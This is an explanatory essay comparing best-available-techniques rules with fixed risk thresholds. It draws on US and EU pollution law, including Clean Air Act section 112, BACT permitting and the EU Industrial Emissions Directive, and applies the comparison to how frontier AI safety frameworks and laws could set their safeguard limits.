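# Best available techniques or fixed risk thresholds: how AI safety rules could set their limits

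## Two ways to set a limit

Rules that protect people from industrial hazards set their limits in two main ways. For a river with factories along it, one kind of rule caps the concentration of a pollutant in the water, however hard that is for the factories to achieve. The other kind requires every factory to discharge no more than the best-equipped one does, regardless of the resulting concentration in the river.

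American water law has used both approaches. From 1948, the federal government encouraged and later required states to choose a use for each body of water, set the water quality that use needed, and make polluters fix the problem when the water fell short. The Clean Water Act of 1972 added national discharge limits, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes for each industry based on what treatment technology can achieve. According to EPA's *Industrial Effluent Guidelines*, these limits "are not based on risk or impacts upon receiving waters". Separate water quality standards and stricter terms in individual permits address the condition of particular rivers.

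Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. They can set a level of risk that no company may exceed, or require every company to do as well as the best existing methods allow. So far they have done a little of each, often without saying which approach they are using.

### The two designs

A fixed risk threshold is a stated level of risk, or a measurable stand-in for it, that a developer may not exceed. In the river example, people care about dead fish and sick swimmers, but the stand-in is the concentration of pollutant, which an inspector can measure in milligrams per litre. The level comes from a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe such thresholds as a measure of the risk that a society or individual is willing to withstand, and trace their modern form to the first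 risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War.

A best-available-techniques (BAT) rule bases the required level of protection on what the best existing methods achieve at bearable cost. The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 defines each word. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" means developed on a scale that lets the industry adopt the technique under economically and technically viable conditions. "Techniques" covers a plant's machinery and how a firm designs, runs and maintains the plant.

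Suppose the river can take 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day before it passes the concentration limit, and ten factories discharge into it. The best-equipped factory discharges 4 kilograms a day and the other nine discharge 9 each, for a total of 85. Under the concentration limit, no factory has to cut its discharge, even though nine of them could more than halve theirs with equipment the tenth already uses. A BAT rule would require those nine to come down to 4 kilograms each, provided they could afford it, which would reduce the total to 40.

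If the town grows until thirty factories share the river and each discharges 4 kilograms, the total is 120 kilograms. This exceeds the water's limit even though every factory obeys the BAT rule. The water standard is stricter in this case. Either average discharge has to fall to about 3.3 kilograms, which no factory has ever achieved, or some factories have to close.

So a fixed threshold may require nothing of an industry or more than it can do, depending on where the limit falls relative to the industry's abilities. A rule based on best available techniques (BAT) always requires roughly what is possible, but it doesn't guarantee how clean the river will be.

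### A number, seldom a device

A BAT rule usually lets firms choose how to meet its limit. According to EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*, the agency identifies the best technology that an industry can afford, sets a limit based on that technology's performance, and lets each plant meet the limit by other means. Under the European directive, authorities likewise base permit limits on the best techniques without prescribing any one of them. A firm may therefore use a cheaper method that achieves the same result, which an order to install a particular device would forbid.

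EPA can enforce a numerical limit only where an approved test method exists for what it limits. Where numerical limits are infeasible, the agency can prescribe "best management practices", such as maintenance procedures, schedules of activities or bans on certain practices. AI safeguards may well be closer to this exception than to the normal case, because few of them have an agreed test.

### Following practice or forcing it

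BAT rules also differ in how far they go beyond current practice. Most follow existing technology. The regulator looks at what good plants already do and requires the rest to match it. EPA, for example, bases its rules for new plants on the "best available demonstrated control technology", so the technology must already have been shown to work. A technology-forcing rule instead sets a limit that no method in use can meet when the rule is made, in the hope that industry will invent one that can.

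EPA's water rules allow some technology forcing. The agency traditionally sets its basic level of control, "best practicable control technology", from the average of the best performers in an industry. But where a whole industry performs badly, EPA may set the level higher than anything the industry has in place, if it determines that the technology can be practically applied. The forcing is mild because the agency must still identify a workable technology.

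Fixed thresholds can also force companies to develop better technology, and can do so more harshly. The 3.3-kilogram limit in the example came from the size of the river and the number of factories, regardless of what treatment equipment could achieve.

The distinction matters in a young industry. If every company's protections are weak, a BAT rule that only follows existing practice will require no more than the best of those protections.

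### Frontier developers and their frameworks

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software and explain laboratory methods. People worry that the same abilities will help somebody build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that a model will do serious damage while acting outside its developer's control.

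A safeguard is any measure that lowers such a risk. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, restrict access, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all required safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring structured ways to estimate residual risk from tests of safeguards. These methods are still some way from measuring it directly.

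Most of the limits that now apply to frontier AI began as companies' own promises. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compared the documents. All twelve described safeguards for models in use. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

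California has since made the practice compulsory for large developers. Its Senate Bill 53 requires them to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that they must also review and update the framework every year. But the developer still chooses the thresholds. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in a mid-2026 paper, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

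Congress may change that. A draft of the SAFE AI Act, one of three frontier AI bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Whoever writes those standards would have to decide what to base them on.

### Compute, capability and risk

The word "threshold" has several meanings in this field. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) began by defining the terms in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which asked 166 experts about thresholds.

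A training compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from August 2026, would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it, but it is a poor guide to danger because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. The experts in the survey widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

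A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements*, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches this threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' published thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare what the companies require of themselves, or to verify that a model has reached a threshold.

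A threshold of estimated risk states how much harm, at what probability, is too much. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a template in which an AI system may add no more than Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals do economic damage of size X with its help. Real examples tend to be less complete. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic sent American lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model found to pose a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. This sets the size of the harm, but the report gives no probability, and without one almost any powerful technology poses "a risk" of a billion dollars' damage. Anthropic soon promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would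 make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Only the last of these is a limit on risk in the full sense. A compute threshold mostly determines which companies or models the rules cover, and a capability threshold determines when extra protection must begin. The exception is what Schuett and colleagues call a red line, a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. It works as a fixed risk threshold, with the capability used as a proxy for the risk.

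Everywhere else, the hard question is how good the safeguards must be once a model has crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI's wording leaves this open with the word "sufficiently". A regulator could set a fixed risk threshold, requiring safeguards that hold the probability of a given harm below a given figure. Or it could set a best available techniques (BAT) rule, requiring safeguards at least as good as the best that any comparable developer runs at an affordable cost. Both rules are compatible with the same capability threshold.

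The European Union has taken a step towards the BAT answer. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains the Act's duties. According to the European think tank interface, the drafters faced the problem that rules that are too specific go out of date before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. They settled on an obligation to meet the "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*.

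The resemblance to environmental law is limited. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to determine what counts as state of the art. They propose requiring a measure to be technically feasible, proportionate in its burden and open to independent checking, which would bring the term close to "available" in the Industrial Emissions Directive. EPA also sets a numerical limit on discharges, whereas the code applies "state of the art" to methods such as testing models and modelling risks, so a developer could use the best tests and still have mediocre safeguards.

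The code also contains thresholds. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must define these tiers in terms of capabilities and may also use risk estimates.

### What divides the two

The choice between the designs depends on which one leaves a developer less room to stop exactly at the limit, and what drawbacks come with that. Evidence can help answer both questions.

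A firm that stops at the legal limit has done nothing wrong, and it has little commercial reason to spend more. The "room" is the gap between the protection a firm provides once it complies and the protection it could provide with existing methods. In the ten-factory example, that gap was 5 kilograms a day for each of nine factories under the water standard, and zero under the BAT rule. The downsides of a limit can include the cost of complying, delays to useful products, improvements that nobody makes because a better method would only raise everyone's obligations, and the residual risk that a rule tolerates because no one yet knows how to remove it. There is a long record of how firms responded to each design in pollution law, but for AI we have to look at whether developers' safeguards cluster at the required level and what happens to them when nothing requires them.

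Supporters of fixed thresholds consider them the principled choice because they target the outcome itself, and Khlaaf and Myers West add that society, not AI companies, should decide the level. The argument for BAT rules is that they work even when the risk is poorly understood, since a regulator can learn which safeguards perform best long before anyone can credibly estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Other proposals combine the two. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. ARI wants a federal floor that can never be lowered, and that takes account of what has proved feasible without being limited to it. A few of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues doubted that any type of threshold suits AI, because the things thresholds refer to are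 so hard to measure well.

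## How a best-available limit is calculated

Before a rule can make every firm match the best, someone has to work out which firms are best, how well they perform, and what the rest can afford. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covers hazardous air pollutants such as mercury, benzene and asbestos, has the most mechanical method. Since 1990 it has required EPA to sort the plants that emit these pollutants into industrial categories and set a performance floor for each category, which is the minimum result every firm must reach, calculated from the results of the best performers.

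### The average of the best

Under the U.S. Code, the limit for a category with 30 or more existing plants must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12% achieve. In a smaller category, EPA averages the best five. A new plant must do at least as well as the best controlled similar source, so a single plant can set the standard for every later one.

An invented industry has ten plants that all make the same amount of the same product. They emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 24 grams of mercury per tonne of output. The best five average 4 grams, so the floor for existing plants is 4 grams, and the floor for any new plant is 2. Seven of the ten plants must cut their emissions, including two of the best five. If those seven cut to exactly 4 grams, the industry's total emissions fall by 63%.

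The floor is a minimum, and EPA must then decide whether plants can go further. At this stage it weighs cost, energy use and side effects on health or the environment. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges to national air rules, described the two steps in *Sierra Club v. EPA* and called the stricter limits "beyond-the-floor". If better filters could bring the ten plants down to 3 grams at an acceptable cost, EPA should set the limit at 3 grams.

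EPA can't consider cost when it sets the floor, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001). A plant that can't afford to match the average of the best plants must still meet the floor, presumably because several of its competitors have already paid for that result. The court also rejected EPA's practice of identifying the control equipment that the best plants used, then setting the floor at the worst result of any plant with that equipment. It required EPA to base the floor on what the best performers actually achieve. Two plants can get very different results from the same type of filter, just as two AI developers can both screen users' requests with a second model and block very different shares of the dangerous ones.

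The limit depends a good deal on how EPA groups plants before calculating it. The statute lets EPA distinguish among classes, types and sizes of plant. Suppose the five dirtiest plants in the example use an older kind of furnace, and EPA gives them their own subcategory. The "best five" in that subcategory are then all five plants, which average 16 grams, so only two have to cut emissions, and only to 16 grams. The cleaner five still have a floor of 4 grams, but the industry's total falls by 15% instead of 63%, even though the formula is the same. For styrene, Congress itself required a separate subcategory for boat builders unless EPA finds that this would defeat the purposes of the law.

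The limit also depends on which plants EPA averages. EPA counts only plants for which it has emissions data. In the larger categories, it must also leave out any plant that has only recently reached the "lowest achievable emission rate", a very strict standard that otherwise applies to new plants in areas with dirty air. This keeps a plant that makes large cuts shortly before EPA writes the rule from tightening the limit for the others.

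EPA then loosens the floor because a plant's emissions vary from one test to the next. Without this allowance, a plant performing as well as the best could break the law by chance. NACAA (2012), the association of state and local air agencies, checked EPA's proposed floors for industrial boilers and found the averages correct to within a few percent. But in most of the proposed subcategories, the floor for new boilers was laxer than the floor for existing ones. The single best boiler cannot emit more than the average of the best 12%, so the allowance must have reversed the order.

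An AI regulator who copied this formula would have too few developers for it to work well. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, so the best five would make up over two-fifths of the group. If a law covered only five developers, the "average of the best" would be the average of all of them. A floor based on the single best developer, as for new plants, would avoid this problem, but everyone's obligations would then depend on one company's test results.

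### Working down from the top

American air law has another procedure that doesn't need many similar plants. Anyone who wants to build a large new source of pollution where the air is still clean must get a permit that requires the "best available control technology". The permitting agency, often a state one, decides what that is case by case. The statute doesn't prescribe a method, but EPA has long preferred the "top-down" method it described in a 1990 draft manual.

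Maine DEP (2015), the state's environmental regulator, summarises the analysis in five steps. The applicant identifies every control technology, eliminates those that are technically infeasible, and ranks the rest by how well they control the pollutant. The applicant then evaluates the most effective one. If its costs, energy use and environmental side effects are acceptable, it is the best available technology for that plant. If not, the applicant has to document why and evaluate the next on the list, continuing until one is acceptable. The permit normally contains a limit, and Michigan DEQ's *A Summary of the EPA Instructions For Conducting a BACT Analysis* defines best available control technology (BACT) as an emission limitation.

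Because the analysis starts with the strictest option, the applicant has to show why it should do less. If it started with the cheapest, the regulator would have to show why the applicant should do more. Wilson, Martin and Friedland (1990), in *A Critical Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Standards*, drew attention to this burden when the approach was new.

State and federal regulators disagreed over a zinc mine in north-west Alaska, whose owner, Cominco, wanted to add a diesel generator. Selective catalytic reduction, which removes about 90% of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, was at the top of the list. The state agency decided that this was not economically feasible and accepted a method that removes about 30%. EPA replied that the better method cost no more than EPA ordinarily considers reasonable, and that Cominco had not adequately shown why it couldn't pay. In 2004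 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that EPA could block the permit.

This looks like a better model for AI than the section 112 formula. A developer could list the known safeguards against a risk such as the theft of model weights, rank them, adopt the strongest and give reasons for each one it passed over. This would work even if there were only one developer. But someone has to be able to rank the safeguards, and an official has to be willing to reject bad excuses. In Alaska, the state agency was unwilling to reject one, and a second regulator had to object.

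### The committee in Seville

The European Union sets its limits for whole industries, as section 112 does, but by negotiation. The European Commission runs the process from an office in Seville. Member states, companies, environmental groups and the EU's chemicals agency exchange data on what plants emit and which techniques they use. A technical working group for the industry reviews the data and drafts a reference document, usually several hundred pages long. The document's conclusions list the best available techniques and the emission levels that go with them. After representatives of the member states vote, the Commission adopts these conclusions as a binding decision, and national authorities must then write them into each plant's permit.

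Much of the data is commercially sensitive. Since a revision in 2024, only the Commission and public officials who have signed a confidentiality agreement may see it in full. Other participants normally get it in anonymous form. AI developers would want similar protection for the details of their safeguards, since both competitors and attackers could use them. But anonymity would be harder to achieve, because there are only a handful of companies and anybody in the field could guess which one a set of figures came from.

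The conclusions usually give emission levels as a range, because the same technique performs differently in different plants. If well-run plants using the best techniques emit between 2 and 6 grams, permits must keep a plant within that range in normal operation, so a plant emitting 6 grams complies as fully as one emitting 2.

Many authorities wrote the loosest limit in the range into the permit. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which made the revision, says they did this without considering whether the plant could do better, and that this discouraged front-runners. Authorities must now set the strictest limit that the particular plant can achieve with the best available techniques. The operator must assess the whole range and analyse whether the plant can meet the strictest end. In effect, Europe has borrowed the American idea of starting with the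 strictest limit and making the applicant justify a looser one.

An authority may set a limit above the range if the plant's location or technical characteristics would make meeting the range cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth. It must publish its reasons with the permit and reassess the exception at least every four years. It may not grant an exception that could put a legal standard for the surrounding air or water at risk.

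It is unclear how much stricter permits will become. Three associations of engine and turbine makers argued in EUGINE's *Implementing IED 2.0* (2025) that authorities do not have to impose the lowest value in the range, only the lowest achievable one. This reading of the text seems right, and it means that a permit's strictness depends heavily on how closely officials examine an operator's claim that it cannot get below 5 grams. Member states had until 1 July 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is little practice to judge by yet.

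### "Best", "available" and the question of cost

Where lawmakers have described a limit only with adjectives, judges have had to decide what those adjectives mean. The main American cases interpret three different statutory phrases, so none settles the general meaning of "best available", but they show where the arguments come from.

Another part of the Clean Air Act, the U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, bases limits on the "best system of emission reduction" that EPA determines has been adequately demonstrated, taking cost into account. Cement makers challenged the first limits for new kilns. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that EPA could consider what it might fairly expect of plants not yet built, not just equipment already in routine use. The projection had to be reasonable and could not be speculative. The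 court also held that EPA had to consider cost but did not have to put a monetary value on the benefits and compare the two. It still sent the limits back because EPA had not properly answered the manufacturers' criticisms of its test data.

In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that EPA could compare costs with benefits when deciding which technology was "best". Power stations that draw cooling water from rivers kill large numbers of fish, and the Clean Water Act requires the "best technology available" for minimising the damage. Recirculating the water would have cut fish deaths by up to 98%, but it would have cost about $3.5 billion a year. EPA did not require it of existing stations because that was roughly nine times the cost of the measures it chose, which already achieved much of the reduction. Environmental groups argued that "best" meant the most effective technology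 the industry could afford. The majority held that it could also mean the technology that produces a benefit most efficiently. The dissenters thought Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it chose the word "best".

The two readings of "best" can lead to very different limits. On the affordability reading, a profitable company has to buy any safeguard that won't ruin it. If costs instead have to bear some relation to benefits, an AI regulator has to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk of a catastrophe, which a BAT rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

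*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned how broadly the EPA could interpret the word "system". The Obama administration had set carbon limits for existing power stations under the same provision as the cement limits. It calculated them partly on the assumption that the electricity industry would shift production from coal to gas, wind and solar. No existing coal plant could have met the limits by improving its own equipment. The Supreme Court struck down the approach by six votes to three. The majority held that a decision of such economic and political weight needed clear authority from Congress, which the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not provide.

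An American AI regulator would face a similar objection if it decided that the best available safeguard for a dangerous model was to release a weaker model instead. A statute meant to allow this would have to be explicit. Clear drafting also matters more now because judges decide for themselves what a phrase like "best available" means. In *Entergy* the Court deferred to EPA's interpretation because it was reasonable, but the Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*.

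Agencies face legal challenges to their limits even when the statute is precisely worded. Section 112 has a numerical formula, yet the D.C. Circuit (2016) addressed about thirty challenges to three sets of limits for boilers and waste incinerators in one ruling.

### Seven pollutants in twenty years

Congress adopted the section 112 formula because the previous version of the section had produced so little. From 1970 the law required EPA to list any air pollutant that might reasonably be expected to increase deaths or serious illness. EPA had to propose a limit within six months of listing a pollutant and make it final within about six more months. The limit had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety", which was a fixed risk threshold expressed in words rather than numbers.

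*Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) describes why EPA had trouble setting limits. Many of the worst pollutants cause cancer, and EPA generally assumed that a carcinogen has no safe dose unless there was strong evidence of one. Under that assumption, only a limit of zero gave an ample margin of safety. No head of EPA wanted to impose zero on whole industries, and the statute did not expressly allow the agency to consider what its limits would cost. Companies were likely to sue over any strict limit, so EPA commissioned ever more elaborate studies, which made the deadlines impossible to meet. Because the deadlines ran from the listing of a pollutant, the easiest course was not to list it.

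By 1990 EPA had listed eight substances: asbestos, benzene, beryllium, coke oven emissions, inorganic arsenic, mercury, radionuclides and vinyl chloride. It had set limits for seven of them, all except coke oven emissions, and only for some of the plants that emitted them. The number can correctly be given as seven or eight, depending on whether one counts limits or listings.

Even these limits were often based more on technology than on risk. For vinyl chloride, a carcinogen, EPA took cost and feasibility into account and rejected a limit of zero. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit told EPA to first decide what level of risk is acceptable on health grounds alone, then consider cost and technology when adding the margin of safety. The court left EPA to decide what level was acceptable.

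EPA issued limits much faster after the switch. It named 174 categories of industry for the new limits, and the law required all of them by November 2000. EPA missed that deadline, and 56 categories still had no final limits by May 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics*. EPA eventually issued all or nearly all of the limits. Its *Air Toxics Reduction* counts 96 regulations covering more than 174 categories. Wichers and colleagues had warned in 1992 that the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one, but it was more effective at least in the number of limits issued.

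The effect on pollution is harder to measure. EPA's *Reducing Emissions of Hazardous Air Pollutants* forecasts a reduction of about 1.7 million tons a year once the limits are fully in place. An undated EPA guide, *Reducing Toxic Air Pollutants*, says emissions from large industrial sources have fallen by nearly 70%. That figure isn't adjusted for plants that closed or would have cut emissions without the limits.

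The formula may not deserve all the credit, because Congress changed several other things in the same law. It wrote the list of 189 pollutants itself, so EPA no longer had to show that each one was dangerous before acting. EPA now regulated an industry at a time instead of a chemical at a time, so one rule could cover everything that came out of a refinery. For this reason, the earlier count of seven pollutants is not directly comparable with the later count of 174 categories. Congress also set deadlines in stages, with 40 categories due in the first two years. If EPA fell more than eighteen months behind, the states had to set limits plant by plant, which gave industry a reason to want the national rule on time. Existing plants got up to three years to comply; previously they had 90 days unless EPA granted a waiver. Congress also kept a risk test, to be applied later, for dangers that remained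 after the technology-based limits.

The list and the deadlines would probably have sped up a risk-based programme too, but EPA would still have had to decide how much cancer was acceptable. The performance floor let the agency issue a limit for benzene without deciding that, and this part of the success seems to come from the best-available design itself. It is also the part most relevant to AI, which has no agreed figure for the acceptable chance of a catastrophe. But a law that required the best available safeguards and let a regulator decide which risks to cover, and when, would lack the list and the deadlines, which were much of what worked in 1990.

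### The argument among the lawyers

While EPA was struggling with its seven pollutants, legal scholars were debating whether BAT rules were a good idea. The best-known attack on them was Ackerman and Stewart's 1985 article *Reforming Environmental Law*, which they reworked for another journal in 1988.

Their main complaint was that uniform limits waste money, because some factories can remove a tonne of pollution far more cheaply than others, and a tonne does more harm in some places than in others. They cited twelve studies that compared traditional regulation of air pollutants with the cheapest way of getting the same result. The traditional rules cost more than four times as much in seven of the studies, about 75% more in four, and only 7% more in one. They thought a reform that saved even a third would free $15 billion a year. They wanted a system of market incentives instead, built on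 the existing permits.

They also objected that BAT rules fall hardest on new products and profitable industries, because a regulator can demand more of them without causing closures. The rules require enormous amounts of technical information, which gives companies much to challenge in court, and a lawsuit often costs less than compliance. They argued that the rules do little to encourage better technology, and that an agency will try to avoid new subjects if it knows each one will take a huge effort.

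Ackerman and Stewart counted toxic air pollutants among the areas that EPA already regulated using BAT, and the vinyl chloride limit suggests that they were at least partly right. If so, the seven-pollutant period was not a clean trial of risk-based regulation, because the statute was based on risk but the limits relied partly on technology. EPA did avoid new subjects during that period, much as they predicted. The avoidance stopped when Congress took the choice of subjects away from EPA but kept technology-based limits.

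Latin (1985), in *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*, defended uniform standards on practical grounds. He argued that critics were comparing real regulation with an ideal alternative that no agency could run. Limits tailored to each plant and place, he argued, require far more information and give companies more openings to manipulate the outcome, so a cruder rule that an agency can write, defend in court and enforce may protect people better. Ackerman and Stewart replied that their reforms would require less of officials than the existing system did, since they would no longer have to determine the right technology for each industry.

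In *When is Command-and-Control Efficient?*, Grossman and Cole (1999) later re-examined the evidence on cost, looking at ten studies compiled by the economist Tom Tietenberg that Ackerman and Stewart had also drawn on. By their count, only one examined real policies, and the rest were simulations or model predictions. Several left out the cost of monitoring and administration. That is a serious omission, because an inspector can check fairly easily whether a filter is in place and working, while a market in pollution permits needs good measurements of emissions from every chimney. Grossman and Cole thought that whether BAT rules are cheaper depends on the technology and institutions of the time, and that uniform rules may well be the better choice early on, when the easy reductions are still available and measurement is poor.

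In *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000), Wagner called the design her favourite innovation in environmental law. She valued such standards because they are even-handed and adaptable, and because agencies can issue and enforce them easily. She also argued that firms ought to do their best when public health is at stake, a moral argument largely missing from the dispute over costs. On this view, it isn't enough for a company to show that the harm it does falls below some line.

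Part of Ackerman and Stewart's case does not apply to AI. A stolen model can do damage anywhere, so there is little to gain from adjusting safeguards to local conditions. Differences in cost between developers could still matter, but the exception among their twelve studies, on sulphate pollution in Los Angeles, shows when they matter less. The air there was so bad that meeting the target required nearly every source to do about as much as it could afford. Shifting work between sources could save little, so the uniform plan was almost the same as the cheapest possible one. If the worst risks from AI also require nearly every developer to do about as much as it can afford, uniform limits would waste little. The objection about information would remain, and it may be stronger for AI than for cement, because the companies know far more about their own safeguards than any regulator does.

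## How risk thresholds for AI are set

A regulator can avoid the arguments over "best" and "available" by deciding how much harm is too much. This approach is appealing for AI because people have good reason to object to the release of a model that makes a mass killing much more likely, even if its developer has the best safeguards in the industry.

### From a probability to a safeguard

A complete risk threshold is a pair of numbers, a severity and a probability. For example, a government might decide that no model may add more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Developers can't measure that probability directly, so someone has to convert the threshold into things they can test.

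In this invented case, ten groups a year try to build such a weapon with the model's help. The work has four hard steps, and a group without expert training has a 10% chance of managing each one. Its chance of managing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The risk that the model adds each year is then roughly:

attempts per year × increase in each attempt's chance of success × share of attempts that the safeguards fail to stop

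Without safeguards, ten attempts stay within the limit only if the model raises each attempt's chance of success by no more than 1 in 10,000, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A model reaches that increase if it doubles a novice's chance of success at a single step, so this doubling is the capability threshold. A developer can test for it by asking volunteers to carry out harmless versions of each step, with and without the model.

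A stronger model doubles the chance of success at each of the four steps, so the chance that a whole attempt succeeds rises sixteenfold, to 16 in 10,000. Ten attempts now add a risk of 1.5% a year, 15 times the limit. To bring the risk back to the limit, safeguards have to stop 14 of every 15 attempts, or about 93%. If the developer suspects its estimate is up to five times too low, it can add a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the measured risk and the limit. Safeguards then have to stop 74 of every 75 attempts, or nearly 99%.

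With a fixed threshold, every demand on the developer follows from a judgement about deaths, which voters can understand and dispute. The demands also stay the same however badly the rest of the industry performs. If the best safeguards in use stopped only 80% of attempts, a BAT rule would allow the model to be released at three times the limit, while the threshold would prohibit its release.

### Aircraft, nuclear plants and dams

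Other dangerous industries already use numerical risk thresholds. The think tank CFG compared nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, weighing it against the technology's benefits. Developers must then show that their products are safe enough.

In aviation, American and European regulators require that any system failure capable of destroying a large airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. They derived the figure from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided the tolerable risk equally among them.

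The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1986 that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's ordinary risk of dying in an accident. This is hard to calculate for a single plant, so the commission's staff use substitute targets. The yearly chance of reactor core damage should be below about 1 in 10,000, and the yearly chance of a large early release of radiation should be below about 1 in 100,000. These are goals, not strict legal limits, but they influence which safety measures the commission requires.

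Dam engineers set stricter limits on the chance of failure as the possible death toll rises. Under American and Australian guidelines for existing dams, the chance of a failure that kills ten or more people should be below 1 in 10,000 per year. For a hundred or more deaths, it should be below 1 in 100,000. An AI rule would need a similar scale, because a single limit for attacks that kill 1,000 or more people would treat an attack that kills 1,000 the same as one that kills a million. Extending the dam scale to 1,000 deaths would give a limit of 1 in a million per year. The invented AI limit is a thousand times laxer, and meeting the stricter one would mean stopping 14,999 of every 15,000 attempts.

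Other industries' methods for setting risk thresholds transfer to AI better than their numbers do. Aviation regulators had decades of crash data, and nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. Terrorists, unlike mechanical parts, also look for another route when one is blocked. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They mildly supported basing AI risk thresholds on those of other industries (0.61), on expert opinion (0.63) or on cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They agreed somewhat more strongly that thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI (0.82).

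### Should the number decide?

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways of using a risk threshold. A company can use it directly, by estimating a model's risk and releasing the model only if the estimate is below the limit. Or it can use the threshold indirectly, by working out in advance which capabilities call for which safeguards and then checking only the capabilities and safeguards. The worked example above uses the indirect approach, and American nuclear regulation mostly does too, though the paper notes that this is unusual among industries.

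Their main argument for risk thresholds is that they are more principled than capability thresholds. A capability threshold by itself gives no reason for where the line is drawn. A common measure of harm also lets a company compare a cyber risk with a biological one and spend its safety budget where it helps most. And a limit that a company sets before seeing test results is harder to explain away when a profitable model exceeds it.

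The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A general-purpose model can do harm in many ways, its abilities change quickly, and there is little history to learn from. Someone also has to decide how many expected deaths the benefits are worth. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide this. They conclude that for now risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them alone, and should play a larger role if the estimates improve.

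Other experts mostly seem to agree. Schuett and colleagues, who ran their survey a few months later, found clear support for letting risk thresholds inform decisions about release (an average of 1.22). Respondents averaged 0.00 on whether exceeding a threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release, mainly because they distrusted the risk estimates. Respondents from companies were less supportive of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else.

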